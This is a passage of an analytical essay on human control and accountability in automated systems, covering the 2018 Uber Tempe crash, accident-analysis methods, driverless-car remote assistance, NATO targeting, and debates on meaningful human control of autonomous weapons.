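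Supervisors could review video from a camera facing the operator but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company kept no record of checks that found no violations, so nobody can tell how common the problem was. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance award. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash.

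The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Uber knew that people might cross outside crosswalks but left the operator to handle that hazard. It trained operators to watch for such crossings, using motorised dummies for practice, but its software did not treat crossing there as a pedestrian's possible goal.

Arizona's rules depended on the operator too. Under an order the governor had signed that month, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that the cars could reach a reasonably safe state on their own after a failure, but a company with an operator on board had to submit nothing. At the federal level, safety self-assessments were voluntary, and the road safety agency did not approve them. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues recount in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*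 that Uber originally planned to test in California but refused to apply for a permit, arguing that a car with a driver did not need one. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Arizona's governor encouraged the company to test there instead.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors, which were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, which cites research that people monitor automation poorly. Hawley had warned of the same problem with Patriot crews. A company that relies on one person to monitor automation for hours should expect lapses.

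### Eight methods, one crash

Stanton and colleagues wanted to recommend a method for a proposed British body that would investigate road collisions. They applied eight methods to the Uber crash and judged how many of Rasmussen's six system levels each normally covers. They also checked each method against seven principles of accident causation drawn from Rasmussen's work, including that several people's decisions contribute to an accident and that working practices migrate towards danger.

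| Method | How it describes an accident | What it showed in this case | Levels (of 6) | Principles (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Decisions and events linked across levels | 39 decisions, actions and events, from missing international standards to the driver's phone | 6 | 6 |
| STAMP-CAST | Flaws in a control structure | Failures at every level, mainly of control rather than feedback | 6 | 5 |
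| EAST-BL | Networks of tasks, information and people or devices | 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 actors fell short | 5 | 5 |
| HFACS | Failures sorted into fixed categories | One driver had too many tasks, and the company missed risky behaviour | 4 | 5 |
| Fault tree | Causes joined by "and" and "or" | An unsafe crossing, disabled braking and a late response had to coincide | 4 | 5 |
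| STEP | A timeline for each participant | The order of events from the garage to the emergency call | 4 | 5 |
| FRAM | Functions whose normal variations combine | 7 of 13 functions departed from what safety required | 4 | 3 |
| Bow-tie | Threats and defences on either side of a hazard | Every defence against six threats failed | 3 | 4 |

All eight analyses included the Volvo's disabled braking, the driver's inattention and the place where Herzberg crossed. Only the AcciMap and STAMP-CAST analyses also included the missing government rules. Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, which they also rated the most practical.

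AcciMap had an advantage, however, because Rasmussen devised both the method and the framework behind two of the four sets of criteria. The researchers acknowledge that AcciMap's good score on the seven principles is no surprise. They also did the analyses and scoring themselves, so the study cannot show whether others would have reached the same results.

The agreement among the eight methods is also weak evidence because all the analyses used the same preliminary report and news stories. A method can help an investigator decide what to look for, but it cannot correct errors in its source material, and the analyses share some errors. They attribute the lack of braking to the disabled Volvo system and do not mention Uber's one-second pause. Several describe the road as unlit, but the NTSB found that five of the six nearby street lights were working and that they lit Herzberg's path well enough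 for a driver to see her. The final report also casts doubt on the STAMP-CAST conclusion about feedback, since it describes unwatched videos and a braking pause that gave the operator no signal.

### Do different analysts get the same answer?

Branford, in a doctoral thesis on AcciMap, pointed out that people had simply assumed the technique was valid and reliable. A method is reliable if repeating the analysis gives the same result, and valid if it identifies the real causes. Both matter because organisations choose remedies based on the results.

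Four studies analysed the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two with STAMP and two with AcciMap. A later comparison found that the causal factors they identified overlapped by 65 per cent between the STAMP studies, 38 per cent between the AcciMap studies, and as little as 8 per cent between studies using different methods. With only two studies per method, the gap between 65 and 38 per cent may reflect the particular analysts. The 8 per cent figure is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that the choice of method can largely determine what an investigation reports.

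Controlled tests are not much more encouraging. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 expert analysts use AcciMap, STAMP-CAST or a newer method, AcciNet. Across 360 comparisons, the correlation between their analyses was only weak to moderate. Analysts who used STAMP-CAST agreed with one another significantly more than users of the other two methods, which fits the *Sewol* figures. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the methods in how well analysts agreed with their own earlier work.

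STPA, the STAMP procedure for finding hazards before an accident, did no better in a similar test alongside two other risk-assessment methods. Its users identified the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity. In a companion study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues concluded that accident analysis methods needed more research before people could use them with confidence.

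One possible remedy is a fixed list of categories, so that analysts at least describe the same thing in the same words. Stanton and colleagues recommend developing one for AcciMap. The evidence that such lists help is mixed. When safety specialists in Britain's National Health Service analysed a medication overdose, a version of AcciMap with added categories scored lower on reliability and validity than the standard version.

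Working in groups looks more promising. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individual users of that method performed poorly, but that their pooled results were much more valid. An organisation that relies on one analyst's diagram should therefore expect to miss a good deal. Pooled analysis still requires judgement. In another health service trial, three teams drew AcciMaps of the same incident and differed on some of the causes and recommendations.

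### Comparison with failure-based methods

Older methods of hazard analysis focus on component failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Neither method is well suited to the Tempe software, which did what its designers had specified.

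*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* (Gomola and Utne, 2024) reviews several comparisons. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards. A study of mobile robots found STPA superior to the bow-tie method but recommended using both. A study of automatic braking in cars applied STPA, FMEA, FRAM and HAZOP, which looks for departures from a design's intended behaviour, and found that each had strengths and weaknesses. These results favour adding STPA to the older methods over replacing them. Most such comparisons judge methods by the hazards they list, but a longer list may include trivial ones.

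A common complaint is that these methods take too much work. Stanton and colleagues note that a STAMP control structure takes time and expertise to build, and accept that Britain lacks the resources to produce an AcciMap for each of its roughly 1,700 road deaths a year. They would reserve the method for major collisions and recurring types. Software adds to the difficulty because a control structure that includes its details may become too large to analyse. To address this, Gomola and Utne model the software's fixed structure and its changing behaviour separately, which makes the analysis more manageable, though it still takes a lot of work.

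Engineers also complain that STPA and AcciMap give no probabilities. Suppose an automated car misjudges one hazard in 1,000 and its operator misses one in ten of those. A fault tree analysis would multiply these rates and predict one unhandled hazard in 10,000, but this is valid only if the operator's miss rate stays at one in ten regardless of how the software performs. An operator who looks away a third of the time, as Vasquez did, might miss one in three, which would raise the result to about one in 3,000. Better software can increase the operator's miss rate if it makes the operator less attentive.

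It is therefore reasonable to reply that a precise number may be misleading, but that doesn't help a manager decide which of many hazards to fix first. The AcciMap of the Uber crash led to 21 possible recommendations with no order of priority. One option is to use a systems method first and then a quantitative one. Gomola and Utne cite a study of an underwater vehicle that concluded STPA provided a good basis for a quantitative risk model.

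The hardest complaint to answer is that no result could prove these methods wrong. Researchers have tried to make them testable by comparing an analyst's list of risks with an expert list and counting hits, misses and false alarms. But when experts reviewed the false alarms in Dallat and Salmon's study, they thought some might be credible risks. They may be right, but if analysts can excuse every false alarm this way, the test is much weaker. A stricter test would have analysts record their findings about a system in advance and compare them with the accidents and near misses that follow.

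### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology and its makers by taking the blame when the system fails, even though other people designed the system and limited what the operator could do. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which the pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

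The legal outcomes in Tempe largely fit this pattern. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No one at Uber faced criminal charges for decisions about the braking, the second operator or the unwatched videos.

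Elish's idea implies that the operator had little control, which fits this case less well. Vasquez had a working brake pedal, a clear view and an explicit rule against using a phone. An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash, so she was not merely a scapegoat. The unfairness is that she and the company faced different consequences, although the company had already caught 18 operators breaking the same rule and still had nobody routinely checking.

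This is partly because a prosecutor can more easily connect a death to one person's lapse than to a series of business decisions by different people. Federal law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. The rule separates the search for causes from the assignment of fault, but it keeps the fullest account of a company's failings out of such suits.

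### Supervision from a distance

When the NTSB reported in 2019, Waymo was the only company with permission to test cars in California without a person inside, and it had not yet begun. By 2026, it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software cannot resolve a situation, such as a blocked road, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a route, but does not normally drive the car. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

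Remote assistance is useful when a car is stuck, and it removes the need for one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. But it leaves the software alone to prevent sudden collisions, because a remote assistant cannot take in a scene and respond within a second or two. It also relies on the software to request help, so it offers little protection when the software misjudges a situation without detecting the error. In Tempe, Uber's software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, so a request for help would have come too late.

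One assistant can serve many cars only if they do not all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request for confirmation. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A driver in each car would not have had to wait for an answer. In Ashby's terms, the remote team had enough variety for an ordinary day but too little for a fault that affected the whole fleet.

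Removing the driver also removes the person most likely to take the blame. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. This time the company was penalized, but the fine was for the false report, not for the design that let the car move with a person underneath it.

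Traffic law is slowly adapting to driverless cars. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when one breaks a traffic rule. These notices give the company and state regulators new feedback on how the cars behave. The law does not settle who would be held responsible for a death that followed a remote assistant's bad advice, and an assistant handling dozens of cars could end up in much the same position as the operator in Tempe.

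## A planned air strike and the people who share control of it

The cases so far are all accidents, but the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof examined a mission in which nothing goes wrong and asked how much of it the pilot controls. The example appears in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, and in the article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). An F-16 attacks a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use GPS to steer themselves to set coordinates. It is night, with thick cloud and heavy rain, so the pilot releases the bombs without ever seeing the target.

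The mission is a typical one, not a real event. Ekelhof drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners, and on targeting courses and exercises. The F-16 carries no autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action). But the example tests an assumption made by many people who call for human control of autonomous weapons, which is that soldiers already control the weapons they have.

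### Decisions before take-off

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO chooses what to attack. The process begins after the alliance's governing council has decided to intervene and set political aims, limits and broad types of target, such as air defences or supply stores. It has six phases, which overlap in practice.

1. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the political aims into military tasks.
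2. Staff find and check possible targets and put them in order of priority.
3. Specialists match each target with a weapon or a non-lethal method, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns each target to the air, land, naval or special forces.
5. The assigned unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
6. Staff assess the results, and their findings feed back into the first phase.

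The second phase is one of the longest and involves several levels of command. Analysts study how the enemy's installations depend on one another, which can take months. For an oil refinery, they need to know which part to hit, because the wrong choice could start a large fire and damage the plant beyond repair. Staff then check that the intelligence is correct and that the target fits the commander's aims, the law and the rules of engagement. A working group reviews each target several times before it goes to a board that includes legal and political advisers, where the commander approves, rejects or suspends it. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work.

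By the time the F-16 takes off, several people have asked whether this compound is a lawful target, and at least one of them had the authority to reject it.

### What remains for the pilot

The pilot's briefing package has six parts:

- a description of the compound
- its coordinates
- an estimate of civilian harm, which is low if the crew follows the planned precautions
- the recommended number and type of weapons
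- the points to aim at
- the weather forecast.

The pilot then follows the steps that NATO forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

| Step | What the pilot does | What others have settled or will do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound | Planners have supplied the coordinates |
| Fix | Relies on the aircraft's systems, normally without seeing the target | Staff have identified the compound and the commander has approved it |
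| Track | Continues to navigate, since the compound does not move | Staff have established its location |
| Target | Loads the coordinates and the bombs' impact course, angle and speed, before take-off or in flight | Lawyers and planners have assessed legality and civilian harm |
| Engage | Presses the release switch when the computer indicates the best moment | Planners have chosen the weapon and aim points, and the bombs steer themselves |
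| Assess | Reports whatever is visible, which may be very little | Other units may have to gather more evidence |

Because the risk to civilians and friendly forces is low, commanders may let the pilot release the bombs without asking for permission again. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is legal. In Baum and Laux's terms, the pilot is a gate, since the bombs stay on the aircraft until the pilot presses the switch. But the pilot has almost no information that could be a reason not to press it.

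Ekelhof concludes that the right question may be whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, rather than whether the pilot controls the weapon. Control is distributed among the people who set the objectives, approve the target, estimate the harm and choose the weapon, and many of them decide before anyone has considered which weapon to use. *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) similarly describes the human role at the strategic, operational and tactical levels.

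### The campaign for meaningful human control

The standard that Ekelhof was questioning came from Article 36, a British campaign group. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the group with putting "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, when he urged the British government to regulate them. The lawyer Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, lists the three elements in the group's original report:

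- **Information.** The operator and others responsible for planning need to know about the target area, why someone or something has proposed an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
- **Action.** A human operator must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

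Roff and Moyes (2016) developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at the United Nations. The legal versions of the standard came later.

The F-16 pilot takes a positive action and belongs to a chain of command that can hold people to account. It is harder to say whether the pilot has enough information. Article 36 held that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in a substantive sense. Ekelhof notes that people can read the pilot's case either way. The pilot acts on the computer's cue, but also expects a particular effect on a known target and has reason to trust the briefing.

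Ekelhof argues that advocates of meaningful human control look too narrowly at the operator and the weapon. This is not quite fair to the original report, which also mentions people who plan attacks. Heather Roff, in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, replies that Moyes's earliest arguments did not require physical control of the weapon, and that human control includes all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. But Moyes also called for control over "individual attacks". Both sides therefore accept that planners matter, but they disagree about whether control over a whole operation can replace control over each attack in it.

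### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years without a theory of what made control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied a theory that sets two necessary conditions for such control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment separate people from the result. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with temperature but not humidity, so it tracks only temperature. Similarly, a targeting organisation tracks civilian safety if a change in that safety changes what it does.

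Suppose that families take shelter in the compound an hour before the strike. The organisation tracks a relevant reason if someone notices, the news reaches the commander, and the commander recalls the aircraft. If the news arrives after the pilot has released the bombs, they still head for the compound, because a JDAM responds only to its own position and the coordinates it has received. Whether the strike meets the tracking condition therefore depends on the whole chain of people and equipment, and on when the news arrives.

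The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. For the planned strike, the obvious candidate is the commander who approved the compound as a target. An engineer who knows how the guidance works may meet the first requirement but may not expect to answer for what happens to the compound.

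The first section distinguished safe control from answerable control. The tracing condition is mostly about answerable control. The tracking condition is about both, since it requires a system to follow people's reasons and counts only moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that autonomous weapons could satisfy the tracking condition, because they thought such weapons could not follow the reasoning international law requires and would be too inflexible to adjust to the morally important features of a battlefield.

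### From conditions to design

An engineer cannot build a weapon from a requirement to "respond to moral reasons", so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that are more practical. They illustrated these with an automated car and a system for screening job applicants. The planned strike can serve as a third example.

1. The system has an explicit domain, which covers the situations in which it ought to operate as well as those in which it can. A JDAM can hit a hospital as accurately as a barracks, so the domain has to come from the commander's guidance, the law and the lists of places that forces may not strike.
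2. People and machines have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. In the example, the pilot's picture comes almost entirely from the briefing, so an error there passes straight into the cockpit.
3. A person's responsibility does not exceed their authority, and their authority does not exceed their ability. The pilot has the authority to release the bombs but little ability to judge the compound. The pilot should therefore answer for entering the right coordinates, and mostly not for what the compound turned out to be.
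4. Clear links connect the system's actions to human decisions. People who make a morally important choice know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator can later work back from the outcome to the choices behind it.

The third property guards against what Elish called a moral crumple zone. It also requires the organisation to make someone else responsible for whatever the pilot cannot answer for.

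The properties are harder to check than to state. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people disagree about morals and that the boundaries of the domain will stay blurred. Researchers have gone further with automated driving. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a model that scores how far each person connected with a car can exert meaningful control over it. For weapons, Calvert reports a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini for "if–then" rules. The "if" part specifies the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part specifies the human control those conditions require. The options include human supervision throughout, human control of every critical event, and "boxed autonomy", in which a person sets the limits and the weapon operates freely inside them.

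### Umbrello's two levels

Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, uses systems theory to defend a form of boxed autonomy. Umbrello argues that nobody can judge a weapon's autonomy from the weapon alone, because the parts of a system limit one another. The argument has four steps.

1. Armed forces constrain everyone who carries out a mission. Planners choose the target area, the rules and the weapon before the mission starts, so neither a soldier nor a machine is "fully" autonomous in the sense of setting its own aims. This is the operational level, which Umbrello takes from Ekelhof's strike.
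2. These limits are not enough, because a weapon may still malfunction or behave in unwanted ways within them. Designers must therefore make it responsive to the reasons of the people who use it, and its behaviour must be traceable to people who understand it. This is the design level, which comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.
3. Each level depends on the other. Planners tell designers what a lawful mission requires, and designers tell planners what the weapon can and cannot do. Without that exchange, commanders would be choosing a weapon they did not understand.
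4. If both levels work, people have meaningful control even over a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. "Full" autonomy is then unproblematic, and more autonomy may even increase human control.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already argued that states could lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and people kept making the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Umbrello adds the design level, but does not advocate building the weapons and acknowledges other objections to them, such as that they harm human dignity.

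Umbrello applies the account to civilian deaths. If a weapon kills civilians within the estimate that planners accepted, the deaths can be traced to the briefing. If it kills far more, investigators should ask whether its designers made it responsive enough to the planners' intentions. If the designers did not, commanders should not have chosen the weapon.

The account rightly rejects the picture of a weapon that acts outside any organisation. It also identifies a link between the designers' side and the users' side that failed in an earlier case. Testers knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody included this in operators' training, and a crew shot down a Tornado.

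However, this conclusion depends on both levels working, so it is weaker than it sounds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that autonomous weapons could reliably respond to every relevant moral reason, though a weapon that did would be less worrying. Umbrello uses their conditions to reach a more favourable conclusion without pointing to a weapon that has met them.

### A chosen target and a described target

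Planning at the operational level also constrains the weapon less in Umbrello's argument than in Ekelhof's example. Umbrello writes that a weapon can kill a civilian only if the civilian is inside the "weapon's envelope" that planners set beforehand. Ekelhof describes the envelope as the area within which the weapon can reach its target. It limits where the weapon can do harm but does not determine what it will hit there. In the F-16 example, the target coordinates determined what the weapon would hit.

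van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, give three naval examples that show the difference. People choose a guided torpedo's target before launch, and the torpedo only carries out their decision. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a type of ship that people have described to it. An unmanned vessel attacks whatever its software classifies as a threat. From the torpedo to the vessel, people settle less beforehand and the machine has more to interpret. Van Diggelen and colleagues find no sharp boundary between carrying out a moral decision and making one.

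The table compares Ekelhof's compound with two other kinds of target. The middle column covers what armed forces call dynamic targeting, in which people choose a target that appears during the mission.

| | Planned compound | Target that people choose during the mission | Target that the weapon selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the object | The commander, before take-off | People in the chain of command, sometimes including the pilot | Software, after activation |
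| What people know about the object | A full target file | Sometimes little more than its location | Only the description it is supposed to match |
| What limits set in advance determine | This compound, its aim points and the weapon | The area, the rules and the kinds of target | The area, the time and the kinds of target |
| What remains uncertain | Whether the compound has changed and the bomb will work | Which object to attack, and whether hurried information is right | Which object the weapon will attack, and whether it really fits the description |

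Human selection does not guarantee good judgement. Ekelhof notes that in dynamic targeting the pilot may not know what kind of target they are attacking or why someone wants it attacked. But even then, a person has chosen that object and can give a reason. When a weapon selects the target, people have approved a description, but nobody has considered the particular vehicle or building that the weapon hits.

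Umbrello recognises part of this problem in the paper's section on limitations, which says that military planning may not provide enough control when a weapon has to adapt to changing scenes and suggests better design as a remedy. Umbrello thinks the problem is greatest for weapons on the ground and sees little harm in replacing the pilot in missions like Ekelhof's. That seems right for a drone that carries a JDAM to an approved compound, because a person has already picked out the target. It does not follow for a drone that searches a valley for rocket launchers, which also flies but has no target picked out by a person.

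### When many people share the decision

One objection to Ekelhof's account is that the more people share control, the less responsibility each of them bears. Suppose again that families have moved into the compound, but this time nobody notices. Each person involved may have a true excuse: the analyst described the site accurately a month ago, the lawyer gave sound advice about the facts in the file, the commander relied on the staff, and the pilot could not see through the cloud. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an account that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from going to war to carrying out the attack, and Umbrello's design level adds engineers, manufacturers and even the state. The tracing condition requires only one person with a proper understanding, but when so many people each know a small part, there may be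 no such person.

For a planned target, the chain of command partly settles who is responsible. A commander who approves an attack takes responsibility for it because of their position, however much of the work others did. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that armed forces, lawyers and ethicists have spent centuries finding ways to keep people accountable when many take part. Records of who checked and approved the target, like the links that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend, would help an investigator determine whether the commander reasonably trusted the staff.

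This answer is less convincing when nobody approved the particular target. Trabucco imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that it will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating, and with one second left the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants. A planner had allowed it to strike in remote areas, and its designers had decided how it would handle unexpected events. Trabucco uses the case to show that investigators should look beyond the operator. It would also be hard to say who decided to attack that vehicle, because the operator had not made a decision and the planner and designers did not know about the vehicle.

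### Does shared control excuse a weak operator?

An armed force could also use the idea of distributed control to excuse giving the operator at the end of the chain no meaningful role. It could argue that because control exists somewhere in the organisation, the operator doesn't need time, information or any real chance to refuse. Treating the pilot's small role as normal could make the "warm body" standard that Hawley criticised in the Patriot programme seem acceptable.

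Ekelhof's example shows that pilots often have little control, but not that so little control is enough. Existing practice may be worse than its defenders assume, in which case the remedy would be to improve it before extending it to new weapons. Planners also cannot know what will happen after they finish planning a strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini, as Calvert summarises them, want a human who is a "fail-safe actor", can be held accountable and exercises moral judgement. Human Rights Watch insists that people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations".

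Defenders of distributed control can accept much of this. Ekelhof says that the operator's role is not negligible and that meaningful human control could still set the threshold for acceptable behaviour. Trabucco examines control during design, operational planning and engagement, but explicitly does not claim that control at these stages together amounts to meaningful control.

Van Diggelen and colleagues offer the most useful division of labour. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand, through "prior control", and keeping "realtime control" for late changes. Prior control gives people time to think but leaves them with older and less accurate information, while realtime control gives them current information but little time. On the night of the F-16 strike, realtime control would mean making sure that someone is still watching the compound and can reach the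 pilot.

### Schwarz on moral agency

Elke Schwarz doubts that better arrangements of this kind can preserve human control once AI is part of the system. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* focuses on weapons in which software finds possible targets and a person remains somewhere in the chain. Schwarz argues that people who work inside a complex technical system come to see and judge the world as the system presents it, so the system also changes the user. The usual view, by contrast, treats such a weapon as a tool that its user directs.

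The argument begins with what moral agency requires. Schwarz draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for whom responsible agents must see themselves as answerable to others, know enough to foresee the likely outcomes and reach decisions in a way that is their own. Three features of AI weapons get in the way:

- **Habits of thought.** People use quick, automatic reasoning for routine tasks and slower deliberation for hard ones. Work with computers encourages the quick kind, which ignores doubt and missing evidence. People also tend to treat an opaque machine as an expert with intentions.
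- **Knowledge.** Software may sort objects by features that a person would never consider. In one experiment, a neural network learned to tell wolves from dogs by their backgrounds, since wolves more often appeared on snow. A soldier who receives a suspicious order may know the commander's prejudices and challenge it, but can rarely know so much about the software.
- **Time.** The military value of these systems lies in speed, and moral deliberation is slow. A prediction that a target is about to escape creates pressure to act.

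Training might help with the first problem, but Schwarz points out that engineers update the software often, so the operator's understanding of it may soon be out of date. Over time, people who approve a machine's choices may lose the ability to make such choices themselves. Schwarz finds it paradoxical that armed forces would adopt the technology partly to reduce moral risk and lose moral competence as a result.

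The evidence for the immediate effects is good, including research on automation bias like that discussed in the Patriot case, but it is weaker for a lasting loss of moral ability. Schwarz infers that loss from how people use machines, and does not cite studies that follow the same operators for years. The pilot Ekelhof describes already releases bombs on a computer's cue, at a target other people have judged, without any AI. This supports Schwarz's claim that a large technical system can reduce a person to a small part of it, but suggests that AI would extend an existing tendency more than create a new one.

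The planners in Ekelhof's strike had time to deliberate, so a defender of distributed control could argue that moral agency belongs with them rather than with the pilot. That argument works only if the planners do their own thinking. If they rely on software to find and rank targets, all three of Schwarz's problems can arise months before the pilot takes off.

### Wood's reply

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, published online in November 2025, Wood (2026) argues that limits set in advance can give people meaningful control of a weapon even if nobody can supervise or recall it after launch. Wood calls a requirement for direct control over every individual attack "a ban in disguise" that would rule out missile defences armed forces have used for decades, and perhaps older weapons that scatter several warheads over an area.

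Wood also rejects the tracking condition as too demanding. Wood's example is an office thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visitor with a medical condition falls ill. The thermostat did not respond to the visitor's needs, but Wood says that it was still under the owner's control and that the owner was careless. This is a good objection to anyone who expects the device itself to understand morality, but it is less effective against Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who apply the condition to people and machine together. Their version is meant to detect this kind of failure, in which the owner was supposed to supply the moral reason and forgot.

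The positive case rests on two kinds of limit. Operational constraints restrict where and when a weapon may act, how far it can travel and what it carries. Targeting parameters specify what it looks for, which sensors must agree and what it must never strike. Meaningful control requires people in the "policy loop", where they set the rules that the weapon carries out in the "firing loop", a distinction Wood borrows from Sean Welsh.

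One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. A responsible commander would keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are at home. Suppose, for illustration, that an area contains ten tanks and, by day, 40 farm machines. The weapon attacks everything it identifies as a tank, which includes every real tank and one in five farm machines. By day it would attack ten tanks and about eight farm machines, so 44 per cent of its attacks would be mistakes. If only five farm machines are out at night, it would attack about one of them, and the share would fall to 9 per cent. The commander would prevent most of the errors by choosing when to use the weapon, without any change to its software.

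The commander in this example should expect the weapon to hit one farm machine but cannot know which. Wood replies that uncertainty does not remove control. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building where enemies are firing also accepts that civilians may be inside. But the soldier chose that building and knows it contains enemies. With the anti-tank weapon, the commander is also unsure whether the object under attack is a military target. Land mines and some existing missiles raise the same problem, so anyone who objects to the new weapon for this reason should say whether they object to those too.

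Wood therefore shows that people can control how much risk a weapon creates and can answer for launching it. That is enough to make them responsible if they send it onto farmland at midday. It does not show that they chose each target, and those who demand control over individual attacks will not accept control over risk as a substitute. How much the difference matters depends on where the weapon is used. In open sea with only warships nearby, giving the weapon a description of its targets may be almost as good as choosing each one, but in a town it is much worse.

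The argument also depends on demanding assumptions. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith and know the weapon's limits, and excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. Responsible use also includes narrow limits on area and time. An armed force that met all these conditions would have the exchange between designers and planners that Umbrello wants.

Wood and Schwarz both start from Fischer and Ravizza, but they mainly consider different people. Wood's commander sets the limits beforehand and can regard the weapon as an extension of their own will. Schwarz's operator receives suggestions from a machine and has little basis for judging them. Wood shares the worry about that operator. Software that recommends targets can lead people to defer to it, even when they approve every strike, because they see the machine's answer first and it influences everything they consider afterwards.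 If that is right, a person who approves targets one by one may have less control than a commander who sets strict limits and then cannot intervene.

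## The 2026 Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school was the kind of target Ekelhof described, a fixed site that staff had put through a targeting process before the strike. But the American record of the site was years out of date and still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Analysts, software and commanders all handled that record before the attack without correcting it.

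### The state of the evidence

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. An officer from outside Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, submitted findings in April, and Centcom had held them since, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. In October, senior officials intended to wait until at least after the midterm elections to release the report, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

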